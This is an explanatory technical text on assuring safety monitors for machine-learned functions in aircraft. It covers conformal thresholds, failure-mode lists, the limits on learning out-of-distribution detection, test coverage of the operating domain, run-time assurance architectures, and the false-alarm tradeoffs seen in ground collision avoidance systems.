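Conformal prediction is a way of setting a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, without assuming Gaussian noise or any other particular distribution. To limit false alarms to a share ε, engineers score n familiar calibration cases, sort the scores, and use the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

With 99 calibration cases and ε = 5%, k is 95. The probability that a new familiar case scores above the 95th-lowest calibration score is then at most 5%, by the same ranking argument as for range checks on training data.

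This stops working when ε is smaller than 1/(n + 1). Then k is n + 1, but there are only n calibration scores. The only threshold that keeps the guarantee is infinite, so the monitor accepts everything. With 1,000 calibration cases, the smallest useful guarantee is one false alarm in 1,001 cases. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per decision would take about 3.6 billion calibration cases.

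The cases must also be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the calibration cases and the new one is equally likely. Images from a few recorded flights are not exchangeable with images from the next flight, because images from the same flight resemble each other. One solution is to use a single score per flight, such as the highest. For two-hour flights, a limit of 10⁻⁵ false alarms per hour is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per flight, which needs at least 49,999 calibration flights, or roughly 100,000 hours. This is less than the 300,000 hours in the table above because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, and the threshold they actually get may be worse than average. The guarantee no longer holds if the airline adds airports or flies in seasonal conditions that the recorded flights don't cover.

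Calibrating on familiar data gives no guarantee about missed detections, because unfamiliar inputs are by definition not exchangeable with familiar ones. Such a guarantee requires calibration cases of the hazard itself. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) obtains them by simulation. In its example, a test pilot flying an aircraft whose exact handling is unknown pushes the rudder one way for a second and then the other way for a second. The manoeuvre becomes unsafe if sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor should warn the pilot 0.25 seconds before that happens.

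Feldman and colleagues simulated aircraft with randomly chosen characteristics until they had 50 unsafe runs. Their monitor uses the last three measurements to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead, then compares the prediction with the nearest safe and unsafe examples. They set the alert threshold from the 50 unsafe runs, using one moment from each run so that correlation within a run doesn't matter. They repeated this with ten separate datasets and tested the monitors on 500 runs. The share of unsafe runs that the monitors missed stayed below the limit they had set.

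With 50 unsafe runs, the lowest miss rate the method can usefully guarantee is 1 in 51, or about 2%. If an aircraft approached the limit once in 1,000 flight hours, that would allow about 2 × 10⁻⁵ missed warnings per flight hour. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1 in 10,000 would take 9,999 unsafe runs, which a simulator could easily supply. But the guarantee applies to a real aircraft only if the aircraft's characteristics are like another random draw from the simulated range and the simulator models the manoeuvre correctly. A quarter of a second also gives a pilot very little time to react.

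The guarantee doesn't cover false alarms, which Feldman and colleagues measured separately. Their monitor raised fewer false alarms in safe runs than all but one of the alternatives they tried. That alternative did better because it used the actual definition of an unsafe run. It applied the same calibration to the predicted sideways acceleration alone, which makes it close to an ordinary limit check. Feldman and colleagues point out that engineers may not have such a simple definition for more complicated hazards.

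## What evidence shows that a monitor covers the cases that matter?

To argue that a sensor monitor covers every kind of failure it is meant to catch, engineers start with a failure modes and effects analysis. They list each way the sensor can fail, estimate how often it happens, work out its effect on the aircraft and name the check that should catch it. They then test each pairing of failure and check by fault injection, deliberately feeding the failure into a real or simulated system and recording whether the check responds in time.

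### A failure list for an angle-of-attack vane

The table shows what such a list might look like for one of an aircraft's three vanes. The rates and detection shares are fictional and only illustrate the arithmetic.

| Failure | Failures per million hours | Check that should catch it | Injected fault | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck: the reading stops changing | 4 | Comparison with the other vanes, once the aircraft manoeuvres | Freeze the reading, then pull up | 99% |
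| Biased: the error is constant | 2 | Comparison | Add 2 to 10 degrees | 98% |
| Drifting: the error grows slowly | 1 | Comparison, once the error passes the threshold | Add 0.1 degrees per second | 99% |
| Oscillating: the error swings back and forth | 1 | Comparison with a fault integrator | Add waves of various sizes and frequencies | 95% |
| Spiking: brief false values appear | 0.5 | Rate limit and fault integrator | Add spikes of various heights, lengths and spacings | 90% |
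| Runaway: the reading goes to the end of its scale | 1.5 | Range check | Drive the reading to either end | 100% |

These failures add up to 10 per million hours. Multiplying each rate by the share missed gives

0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0 = 0.19 missed failures per million hours.

The monitor therefore catches 98.1% of failures, weighted by how often they occur. Three vanes would produce about 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ missed failures per flight hour. If every miss were hazardous, that would be nearly six times the limit for hazardous failures. The table also suggests improving the detection of oscillations and spikes, which make up only 15% of the failures but more than half of the misses.

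A manageable number of fault-injection tests can measure the share of faults that a check detects. If a check catches all of 300 injected faults, its miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. In the Airbus simulator tests by Rosa and colleagues, there was one miss in 2,106 runs, which implies a miss rate of at most about 0.23% at the same confidence level. Both figures assume that the injected faults resemble real ones in size, timing and phase of flight.

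### Why unfamiliar inputs have no denominator

The 98.1% is a share of the total rate of the listed failures. For an OOD detector, the equivalent total would include every input unlike the training data, weighted by how often it occurs. Some of these inputs can be listed, such as fog, a cracked lens or a runway with an unusual surface, but many others cannot because nobody has thought of them.

Without weights, the average miss rate depends on the mix of test images the researchers choose. The Mahalanobis detector described earlier wrongly accepted 9% of images of house numbers and 84% of photographs of places. It would miss 16.5% of a test set with nine house-number images for every photograph of a place, and 76.5% if the proportions were reversed, but neither figure predicts how the detector would do in service.

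### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can, in general, learn the familiar inputs so well that it recognises everything else as unfamiliar. A list of the cases that matter is therefore still needed.

In their setting, a detector trains on familiar examples only. If a share α of the inputs it later meets is unfamiliar, its error rate is

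R = (1 − α) · R_in + α · R_out,

where R_in is its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts. Detection is "learnable" over a set of possible situations if some training method approaches the best error rate available to its family of detectors as the number of familiar examples grows. It has to do so in every one of those situations, at a rate that holds for all of them.

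Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs can make out-of-distribution detection impossible to learn. Suppose haze makes some pictures of familiar and unfamiliar runways look identical. These pictures make up 10% of the familiar inputs and 30% of the unfamiliar ones, and the detector classifies all the others correctly. If α is the share of all inputs that are unfamiliar, accepting the hazy pictures gives an error rate of 0.3α, while rejecting them gives 0.1(1 − α). Accepting is better only if α is below 25%. The training pictures contain no information about α, so collecting more of them doesn't help determine which choice is better. If every pairing of familiar and unfamiliar distributions is possible, detection is not learnable for any family of detectors that offers a real choice of what to reject.

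Removing the overlap is not enough. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for families that meet three conditions:

- The family has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns a type of model can fit.
- For every possible input, at least one detector in the family would reject it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family can accept.

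Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. When in-distribution and out-of-distribution data do not overlap, detectors built from fully connected networks can learn to separate them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera technically meets that condition, but even a 100 by 100 pixel greyscale image has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. With finitely many inputs, the family of detectors must also be flexible enough to draw almost any boundary between accepted and rejected inputs.

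Changing the performance measure doesn't avoid the problem. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar results for AUROC. They also find that detection is learnable under some conditions, such as when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

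Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, disprove a more hopeful conjecture from the 2022 paper and show what extra knowledge would help. If engineers know that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept only inputs within τ of a training example. It then misses no unfamiliar inputs, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region. To know in advance how many examples are enough, the engineers also need a limit on how far apart familiar inputs can be. A known limit on how abruptly the density of familiar or unfamiliar inputs can change could replace the assumption that this gap exists.

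Any guarantee about a monitor depends on an assumption about the unfamiliar inputs, even after testing on a chosen set. If a detector catches 99% of foggy and blurred pictures, that is evidence about the kinds of fog and blur tested. Extending the claim to snow requires a reason, such as a measured gap between snowy pictures and the training data. Near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training data, are difficult because there may be no such gap.

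These theorems concern what a method can guarantee across a whole set of situations, so they don't show that a detector will fail on any particular hazard. They also apply to sensor monitoring, where engineers make the problem solvable by specifying in advance how faulty readings differ from healthy ones.

### When the failure list is incomplete

Sensor engineers can get that specification wrong, as the Qantas 72 accident showed. According to the ATSB, Northrop Grumman, which made the faulty ADIRU, had not identified the failure in its safety analysis. In its design and testing, Airbus had not fully considered the effects of frequent spikes. The unit's built-in tests covered almost all potential problems, including the failures that Airbus had identified, but none could detect this one in the air data. The unit still met Airbus's specification for the rate of undetected failures.

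Avionics monitoring therefore differs from OOD detection in having a list of failures, though an incomplete one. An incomplete list is still useful, partly because service records can show how much it left out. The failure missing from the list occurred three times in 128 million unit hours. At one failure of any kind per 17,500 hours, the units would have failed about 7,300 times in that period, so the missing failure accounted for roughly one in 2,400. Its rarity doesn't make it harmless, but nobody can yet make the same calculation for unfamiliar images.

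An angle-of-attack signal is also a single number that changes over time, so faults with different causes produce the same few effects. Nobody had anticipated that an ADIRU would label altitude as angle of attack, but the result was a spike, which a monitor can catch whatever its cause. A picture has millions of values, which can go wrong together in far more ways.

Once an entry is on the list, testing it can take little effort. For the QF72 flaw, the hard part was realising that pairs of spikes mattered. The harmful pattern required a second spike to be present 1.2 seconds after the first began. Suppose testers had injected pairs of spikes, each 0.4 seconds long, with a random delay of up to 10 seconds between their starts. One pair in 25 would have met the condition, so 100 pairs would have exposed the flaw with a probability of about 98%.

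After the accident, Northrop Grumman modified the unit to detect such failures better, and engineers working on other aircraft can add this type of failure to their own lists. Designers of an OOD detector can also add an image it missed to their tests, but it is much less clear which other images that image represents.

### Listing hazardous conditions

A list of conditions that could make the model fail dangerously can substitute for a failure list. A NASA report, *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), recommends exploring the operational design domain (ODD) systematically, much as engineers look for hazards in a conventional aircraft system. Engineers write scenarios of how people will use the system, vary the conditions and work out what each failure would do.

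For a runway finder, the list of conditions might include low sun on a wet runway, snow over the markings, a dirty lens and a similar-looking road beside the runway. Airport weather records could show how often some of these occur, and flights or simulations could measure how often the monitor misses them. This gives a total number of cases from which to calculate a miss rate for the listed conditions.

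The list can still omit a condition. Agogino and colleagues call one common idea of complete data "internal" because it assumes that engineers have already identified every relevant characteristic of the operating environment. Their report also uses the data categories of Kaakai and colleagues, which together cover every possible input. But they do so only because one category, novelty, is a catch-all for whatever the ODD failed to describe, and engineers can't test that category without examples.

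Random testing is a poor way to find failures if the model is already good. If it fails on one input in 10,000, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of finding no failures. Agogino and colleagues suggest adaptive stress testing, in which a learning algorithm changes the simulated environment to provoke failures. This can find conditions that the developers overlooked, but only ones that the simulator can produce.

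The report says that tests of extreme and unusual cases are necessary but may be incomplete, and it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a given level of risk. It also relies on the surrounding system to filter out inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) before they reach the model, so evidence that the training data cover the ODD doesn't show that the filter works.

### Damaging images on purpose

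For images, the closest equivalent to fault injection is a synthetic corruption suite. Engineers take pictures with known correct answers, add fog, blur or noise at several strengths, and measure how the model and monitor respond. They can repeat the test exactly after every software change. They need to report results separately for each kind of corruption, because a monitor can do well on some kinds and badly on others, as the runway finder's monitor did.

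The suite contains only the kinds of damage that someone chose to include, usually applied one at a time. Dario and colleagues used five kinds at three strengths, giving 15 damaged versions of each picture. If each kind can be absent or present at any of the three strengths, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. A computer could generate them all, but they would still show the same runways in the same surroundings.

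EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, which Airbus Protect and two partners wrote for the agency in 2024, distinguishes changes to an image's pixels, domain, objects, scene and scenario. A test suite that changes only how a scene looks, for example by adding fog or blur, gives little evidence of how a monitor handles changes to what is in the scene, such as a lorry on the runway. The report supports using the operational design domain to decide which changes to generate, but warns that the possible inputs quickly become too numerous to sample exhaustively.

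Designers can also tune a monitor to the test suite, which can make the results misleading. For example, Lee and Kang's detector lost 20 points of AUROC when the unfamiliar images came from new datasets. A fairer test would hide some kinds of damage from the team that builds the monitor. Even then, the suite doesn't show how often the damage occurs in service.

### Counting combinations of conditions

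Engineers could instead try to show that their tests cover the whole ODD. The MLEAP team looked for ways to measure whether a dataset is complete and representative. It drew on more than 80 references, identified more than 15 factors that affect the answer, and tried the most promising methods on aviation data. None of the methods could isolate even a subset of the factors, and all needed experts to interpret the results carefully.

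Two years later, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, proposed a stricter test for completeness, which has five steps:

1. Combine closely related parameters where this hides no safety-relevant difference.
2. Find out how the remaining parameters depend on each other.
3. Remove combinations that are impossible or don't affect safety.
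4. Divide each parameter's range into intervals, called bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more.
5. Check whether the tests include at least one example of every remaining combination of bins.

They tried it on VCAS, the research system that advises pilots to climb or descend. It has five inputs: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft, the time to their closest approach and the previous advice. With the chosen bins, the number of combinations is

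100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000.

The team then assumed that the other aircraft stays level and ignored the previous advice, which left 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000. Next, it removed altitude differences too large to close in time. If one aircraft can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute and a conflict means passing within 100 feet vertically, the largest relevant difference at t seconds is

100 + 3,200 · t / 60 feet,

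up to the ODD's limit of 1,500. At ten seconds, this is about 633 feet. The team also removed cases in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically.

| Stage | Combinations | Covered by existing tests |
|---|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 | Not reported |
| Other aircraft level, previous advice ignored | 192,000 | 6,455 (3.36%) |
| Irrelevant combinations removed | 76,416 | 2,001 (2.62%) |

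The existing data had 1.97 million records but missed more than 97% of the remaining combinations. This low coverage is unsurprising because the data came from simulations run for other purposes. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is useful because engineers can turn it into new tests.

The coverage percentage depends heavily on earlier choices, such as bin width. Halving the width of every bin would create about eight times as many combinations, while using a single bin per parameter would give 100% coverage after one test. Most of the reduction came from simplifying two inputs, and the result doesn't apply to encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends.

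Excluding aircraft that are moving apart vertically is also unsafe. Stefani and colleagues say that these aircraft are not in danger, so their method keeps every safety-relevant combination. But an aircraft that is 40 feet below another and descending at 300 feet per minute five seconds before their closest approach will be only 65 feet below at that point, well inside the paper's own 100-foot limit. Removing such cases also means that nobody has to check whether the system would wrongly tell a separating aircraft to turn back towards the other.

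Full coverage would show only that the tests had included every combination of inputs at least once. According to the paper, this is necessary but not sufficient for safety, because the model could still give a wrong answer elsewhere in the same bin. Coverage also counts combinations of inputs, not the patterns that form inside the network.

### Covering a range in the wrong proportions

A dataset can reach every bin and still be unlike real operations. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), the team measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

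D = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the share of cases that should fall in bin x and Q(x) is the share that does. Suppose a parameter has two bins that should each hold half the cases, but the data put 90% in one and 10% in the other. Both bins contain data, so coverage is 100%, but D is about 0.51. The paper rates anything from 0.5 upwards as a failure.

Relative altitude in the VCAS data showed a similar problem. The records filled about 90% of the bins, but D was 1.04 because most records lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. The same data counted as "good" under Cramér's V, another measure of mismatch. A standard chi-squared test could not help choose between the two measures, because with so many records it rejected even a parameter that matched its target almost perfectly.

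The targets were also assumptions, based on expert judgement rather than on records of real traffic. A poor score could therefore mean that the data were unrepresentative or that the target was wrong. Stefani and colleagues chose their own pass marks because EASA's guidance sets none.

For a model with a few numerical inputs, this work can partly supply the list that OOD detection lacks. If engineers apply the count to the training data, the empty combinations are a finite set of unfamiliar inputs within the ODD. They can test the detector on each one or reject them all. For a camera, the bins describe only the conditions in which it takes the picture. Two pictures that match in altitude, position, weather and time of day fall in the same bin, even if only one shows a lorry on the runway.

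## Should the monitor watch the model's inputs or its outputs?

Output monitoring directly checks limits that engineers can list, such as that the aircraft must not leave the taxiway or hit the ground. It doesn't require them to list every way an image can be unfamiliar, which nobody can do. It works if the aircraft has an independent way to tell that the model's answer is wrong and enough time to act. If either is missing, designers have to rely more on checking the input.

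### A trusted monitor around an untrusted function

Run-time assurance lets an aircraft use a function that nobody can fully verify by surrounding it with parts that engineers can verify. The system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted function, such as a neural network that steers the aircraft, produces a command.
2. A trusted monitor checks that command, or the aircraft's motion, against a limit.
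3. If the check passes, a switch sends the command to the controls.
4. If the check fails, the switch sends a command from a simpler, trusted backup instead, such as a controller that brakes to a stop.

*ASTM F3269* (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) traces the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues named in 1998. The architecture uses one controller for performance and a simpler one for safety. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 under the slogan "using simplicity to control complexity".

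In 2017, the standards organisation ASTM published F3269, a practice for drones based on this idea. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which ASTM still listed as active in March 2026. It adds an input manager, which checks the range, validity and consistency of data before the monitor and backup use them. These ordinary sensor checks protect the trusted parts rather than the neural network.

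The trusted parts need as much rigour as the untrusted function would need without them. Aviation grades this rigour by design assurance level (DAL), from A, the highest, to E. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, if a steering function would need level A, the monitor, switch and backup around it need level A too.

ASTM also requires designers to work out where the arrangement protects the aircraft:

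protected region = (conditions some monitor covers) ∩ (conditions some backup covers).

If a monitor works all the way to touchdown but the backup is a go-around that needs at least 20 metres of height, the system protects the aircraft only above 20 metres. Designers must find another backup for the last 20 metres or not use the learned function there.

F3269-21 requires the safety monitor to watch the untrusted function's output, the command that leaves the switch, the aircraft's behaviour, or some combination of these. The list doesn't include how familiar the function's input is, so an OOD detector alone would not meet the requirement, though designers could add one to a monitor that does.

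### The timing condition

Detecting a failure helps only if the backup still has time to work:

t_detect + t_switch + t_recover < t_hazard,

where t_hazard is the time from the start of the misbehaviour until the aircraft would cross a limit it must not cross. ASTM tells designers to count every delay, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. The practice therefore uses two limits. The outer one is the boundary of safe operation, and the inner one is the threshold at which the monitor switches to the backup.

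*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A monitor must therefore check both whether the vehicle is inside the boundary now and whether the backup can still keep it there.

Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at v = 10 metres per second and must stay within six metres of the centreline. Its network misjudges the line, and the aircraft heads 5 degrees away from it. Detection and switching together take t = 0.8 seconds, and the brakes slow the aircraft at a = 2 metres per second squared. Before it stops, it travels

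v · t + v² / 2a = 8 + 25 = 33 metres,

which takes it 33 · sin 5° ≈ 2.9 metres further sideways. The monitor therefore has to act by the time the aircraft is 3.1 metres from the centreline. At half the speed, the aircraft drifts only 0.9 metres while stopping, and the threshold can move out to 5.1 metres.

Any extra delay leaves less time for recovery, so the threshold has to move inwards. A persistence filter meant to prevent false alarms can therefore cause them. If the filter adds 0.9 seconds, the threshold would fall from 3.1 metres to about 2.3, and an aircraft that normally wanders by two metres would come close to triggering the monitor on every trip.

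### Two monitors on one taxiing aircraft

The input monitor on this aircraft is an out-of-distribution detector for the camera images. An output monitor can either compare the network's position estimate with satellite and inertial data, or check whether the aircraft is about to leave the safe strip without using the estimate.

Suppose low sun starts to dazzle the camera, and two seconds later the network's estimate goes wrong. The aircraft then drifts sideways at about 0.87 metres per second and reaches the 3.1-metre threshold 3.6 seconds later. An input monitor that detected the glare immediately could warn 5.6 seconds before the check on the aircraft's motion. A comparison of positions would raise an alarm at some time between the two.

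The table compares the two for several failures, assuming that the input monitor scores each image separately.

| Situation | Input monitor | Output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The image is ordinary, but the network puts the centreline 5 m too far left | Misses the error | Catches it |
| The camera freezes on an ordinary image | Misses the fault | Catches it once the aircraft has moved far enough |
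| A software fault corrupts the network's answer | Misses the fault | Catches it if the error is large enough |
| Glare begins, but the network is still right | Can warn early | Has no error to detect yet |
| The image is unfamiliar and all position references have failed | Can still warn | Cannot check the answer |
| A lorry is on the centreline, and the position estimate is right | May flag the picture | Misses the lorry |
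| The surface is unfamiliar, but the network is right | Raises a false alarm | Correctly accepts |

An output monitor's accuracy is limited by the accuracy of its reference. Suppose the satellite position has Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the monitor raises an alarm if the network's position differs from it by more than 4 metres. If each satellite error lasts about 100 seconds, the monitor makes about 36 independent comparisons an hour and would raise a false alarm about once every 440 hours. But it would miss a 3-metre error by the network 84% of the time, and 3 metres is about half the room available on this taxiway.

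Comparing the network's output with a reference is easier on approach, where a small error in finding the runway in an image can move the calculated position by hundreds of metres. Even a coarse satellite position would expose an error that large. A reference that is too coarse or too intermittent to steer by can still catch large errors, so an aircraft with a trustworthy reference may still need the network.

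### What each placement is good for

The main advantage of output monitoring is that engineers can define the safety property in terms of the aircraft's behaviour, such as "stay within six metres of the centreline". This definition doesn't involve images or training data, so they can analyse and test the monitor without either. They also don't need to anticipate the cause of an error, because the monitor responds in the same way whether the cause is glare, a new type of paint or a software fault.

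Monitoring outputs makes the model easier to update. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. ASTM likewise intends its practice to let engineers upgrade the untrusted function after certification with few changes to the approval. By contrast, adding images of a new airport to the training set changes what counts as familiar, so engineers would have to rebuild and retest an OOD detector.

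Output monitoring also doesn't reject a correct answer just because the input is unusual. The runway finder's input monitor discarded nearly all of the network's correct answers in heavy fog, whereas a position check with a good reference would have kept them.

One reason to watch inputs is that doing so gives an earlier warning. The extra seconds matter a great deal if a pilot has to look up, understand the situation and take over, but not much if the backup is a brake that works almost at once. The warning is useful only if unfamiliar inputs predict errors, however, and for the runway finder they did so poorly.

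The stronger argument for monitoring inputs is that some perception outputs can't be checked against an independent source. Torens and colleagues' network detects people on a landing pad. If it misses someone and reports an empty pad, satellite and inertial data can't reveal the error, and a plausibility check won't flag it because an empty pad is a plausible result.

Designers can sometimes create a reference by adding a different kind of sensor. A thermal camera might detect a person that an ordinary camera's network missed, although it could miss one against hot concrete. Without such a sensor, warnings can come only from checks on the operating conditions, the image and the network's internal features.

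### The 2020 taxiing demonstration

In September 2020, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace presented a taxiing system that used both placements but gave them very different authority. A network estimated the centreline's position from camera images to guide the steering. Three trusted monitors estimated how far the aircraft had strayed:

- The preferred monitor integrated the velocity from satellite navigation.
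- A conventional vision algorithm looked for the painted line. The system used its estimate if satellite navigation was unavailable or less accurate.
- An inertial monitor integrated acceleration when neither of the others was available.

The system could respond with one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance, so the aircraft can safely stray further before it has to stop, as in the calculation above. It also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitors' confidence to increase, which avoids some needless stops on the runway.

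The familiarity monitor, an autoencoder, had a smaller role: it helped the system decide when to return to normal after slowing or halting. If it wrongly classified an image as familiar, the aircraft might resume too early, but the three position monitors would still be checking it.

The team trained the network badly on purpose to provoke failures. One version was trained only on morning images and tested on taxiing at 16:00, and another was trained only on afternoon images and tested at noon. In the runs Cofer showed, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The presentation gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so it shows that the architecture can work but not how reliably.

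The three monitors were also not fully independent. Small errors accumulate when integrating velocity, so a bias of 0.05 metres per second becomes a position error of 3 metres after a minute. The system corrected this drift by resetting the satellite estimate with the vision algorithm's result. If rubber marks or glare misled the vision algorithm just before a reset, the error could pass into the preferred monitor. Cofer's slides raise a broader doubt about whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network.

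Later work gave input monitors more authority. In the 2023 X-Plane taxiing tests described earlier, an autoencoder could hand control to the backup itself.

Some learned functions have flown with a person as the backup. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a neural network from an experimental aircraft that flew over two decades. The network learned the difference between the aircraft's real behaviour and the designers' model of it, while a safety pilot watched and could take over. A pilot as backup works for flight tests, but the timing condition has to include the pilot's reaction time.

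### What ground collision avoidance shows about false alarms

The best-known fielded example of run-time assurance protects against errors by the pilot, who is the untrusted function in this case. The US Air Force's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a terrain map and takes over if a crash is imminent.

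Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system needed to detect only that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not that the pilot was unconscious.

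According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system has three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does nothing if it can't confirm a danger.

This priority determined the timing. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that pilots flew test dives at many angles and didn't want to get closer to the ground than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The designers therefore made the system act when only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remained. By then, an alert pilot would normally have pulled up. Engineers kept adjusting the system after a 2010 test project with more than 2,000 automatic recoveries. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* lists changes to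 the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers that reduced nuisance activations and widened protection.

The F-16 can wait so long only because it has a powerful backup, a 5 g climb. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, note that certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. In a 20-degree dive at 100 metres per second, an aircraft loses about 15 metres while pulling out at 5 g and about 61 metres at 2 g, ignoring the time needed to start the manoeuvre. The gentler recovery therefore has to begin about 1.3 seconds earlier. Adding this to the F-16's 0.25 to 0.8 seconds gives roughly 1.6 to 2.1 seconds, when many pilots would still be flying towards the ground on purpose. LeClair and colleagues suggest that offering several escape routes, such as turns as well as climbs, can partly compensate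 for the gentler recovery.

Tests of a small-aircraft version of the ground collision avoidance system show that it can prevent most collisions and still take control unnecessarily too often. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, simulated more than 60,000 flight conditions in a Cessna 172, and the system prevented 98.45% of the collisions. They then ran it on recorded tracks from more than 8,000 real flights, and in 34.05% of them it would have taken control at least once without need.

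Most of the unneeded activations were near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground to land. The system can suppress activations inside rectangles drawn around runways. Hook and colleagues measured the effect of this using one month of data, about 930 flight hours.

| | Suppression off | Suppression on |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 3,482 | 1,819 |
| Activations per flight hour | 3.7 | 2.0 |
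| Flights with no activation | 40% | 66% |

Suppression nearly halved the activations but removed protection inside the rectangles. The remaining rate is probably somewhat too high, because the team had to estimate bank angle and other values from position broadcasts, and at least one activation came from an altitude error in the data. Even so, two an hour is far too many. LeClair and colleagues propose a goal of one nuisance activation per 1,000 flight hours in cruise, and no more than one per ten hours in continuous low flight over mountains.

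They report few nuisance activations in their own flight tests, which covered 53 flights and 61.3 hours. But even with none, that much testing could establish with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.05 per hour, which is 50 times the cruise goal.

### Why the backup limits false alarms

Every false alarm puts the aircraft on its backup. If false alarms occur f times per flight hour, and each use of the backup has a probability b of causing a hazardous situation, then

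f · b ≤ permitted rate.

Suppose a needless halt on a runway has a 1 in 10,000 chance of creating a hazardous situation, perhaps because another aircraft is about to land. If the limit for such situations is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the monitor may cause at most one needless halt in 1,000 hours. If slowing down has only a 1 in a million chance of creating a hazardous situation, one false alarm in ten hours is acceptable. A system with several levels of response can therefore reserve the riskier responses for its most reliable monitor.

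LeClair and colleagues compare such harm with the benefit using a risk ratio, the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. Suppose small aircraft hit the ground ten times per million flight hours, and a system reduces this to 0.2 but causes one new collision through false activations. The ratio is 1.2 / 10 = 0.12, a large improvement. If false activations caused ten new collisions, the ratio would be 1.02, and the aircraft would be slightly safer without the system.

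On this reasoning, they propose accepting, near airports, up to 10⁻⁴ false activations per flight hour that create a collision risk. This is looser than the usual limit for a hazardous failure, even in the smallest aircraft, but they justify it because a crash is nearly certain when the system is really needed. The same argument would be hard to make for a monitor of a learned steering function, because the learned function itself adds the risk the monitor is meant to control. Such a monitor also can't do nothing when it is unsure, as Auto GCAS does, unless an alert pilot is there to correct the network.

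Repeated use of a backup can also make it less safe. A go-around is routine, but if the monitor rejects the first approach because of haze, it will probably reject the second too, and the aircraft will have less fuel. Switching rapidly between the network and the backup also causes trouble. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish systems that return to the main controller as soon as the aircraft is safe from latched systems, which stay on the backup until a set release condition holds. Latching prevents rapid switching but makes each false alarm last longer.

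Another option is to replace the switch with a filter that changes the command only as much as safety requires. If the network commands 5 degrees of left steering but more than 2 would take the aircraft off the taxiway, the filter reduces the command to 2. A false alarm then slightly weakens the turn instead of stopping the aircraft. But the filter needs a boundary defined by the aircraft's position and motion, which an OOD score doesn't provide.

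An input monitor with frequent false alarms can therefore trigger only very mild responses. The detector in the earlier example, with scenes lasting ten seconds, raised about 18 false alarms an hour. To stay within 10⁻⁷ hazardous situations per flight hour, each response could have at most about a 6-in-a-billion chance of causing one. Recording the image for engineers to examine later would meet that limit, but stopping on a runway would not.

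## How can a monitor be assured when it is itself a learned model?

Nobody can count the design mistakes left in software, so aviation standards control how carefully engineers develop and check it. These standards apply to a monitor as well as to the function it monitors. Engineers know how to meet them for a monitor that follows written rules, but meeting them for a learned monitor is harder because it has the same problem that made the learned function need a monitor.

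### How engineers assign a level

ARP4754B, the industry's recommended practice for developing aircraft systems, bases each function's design assurance level (DAL) on the worst failure that a mistake in it could cause. In a comment published in EASA's *Appendix 1 to ED Decision 2017/015/R* (2017), Airbus summarized this principle by saying that development should be "commensurate with the severity" of the failures it can contribute to. The level is A if the worst failure is catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor and E if it has no effect on safety. Engineers then assign levels to the software and hardware that carry out the function.

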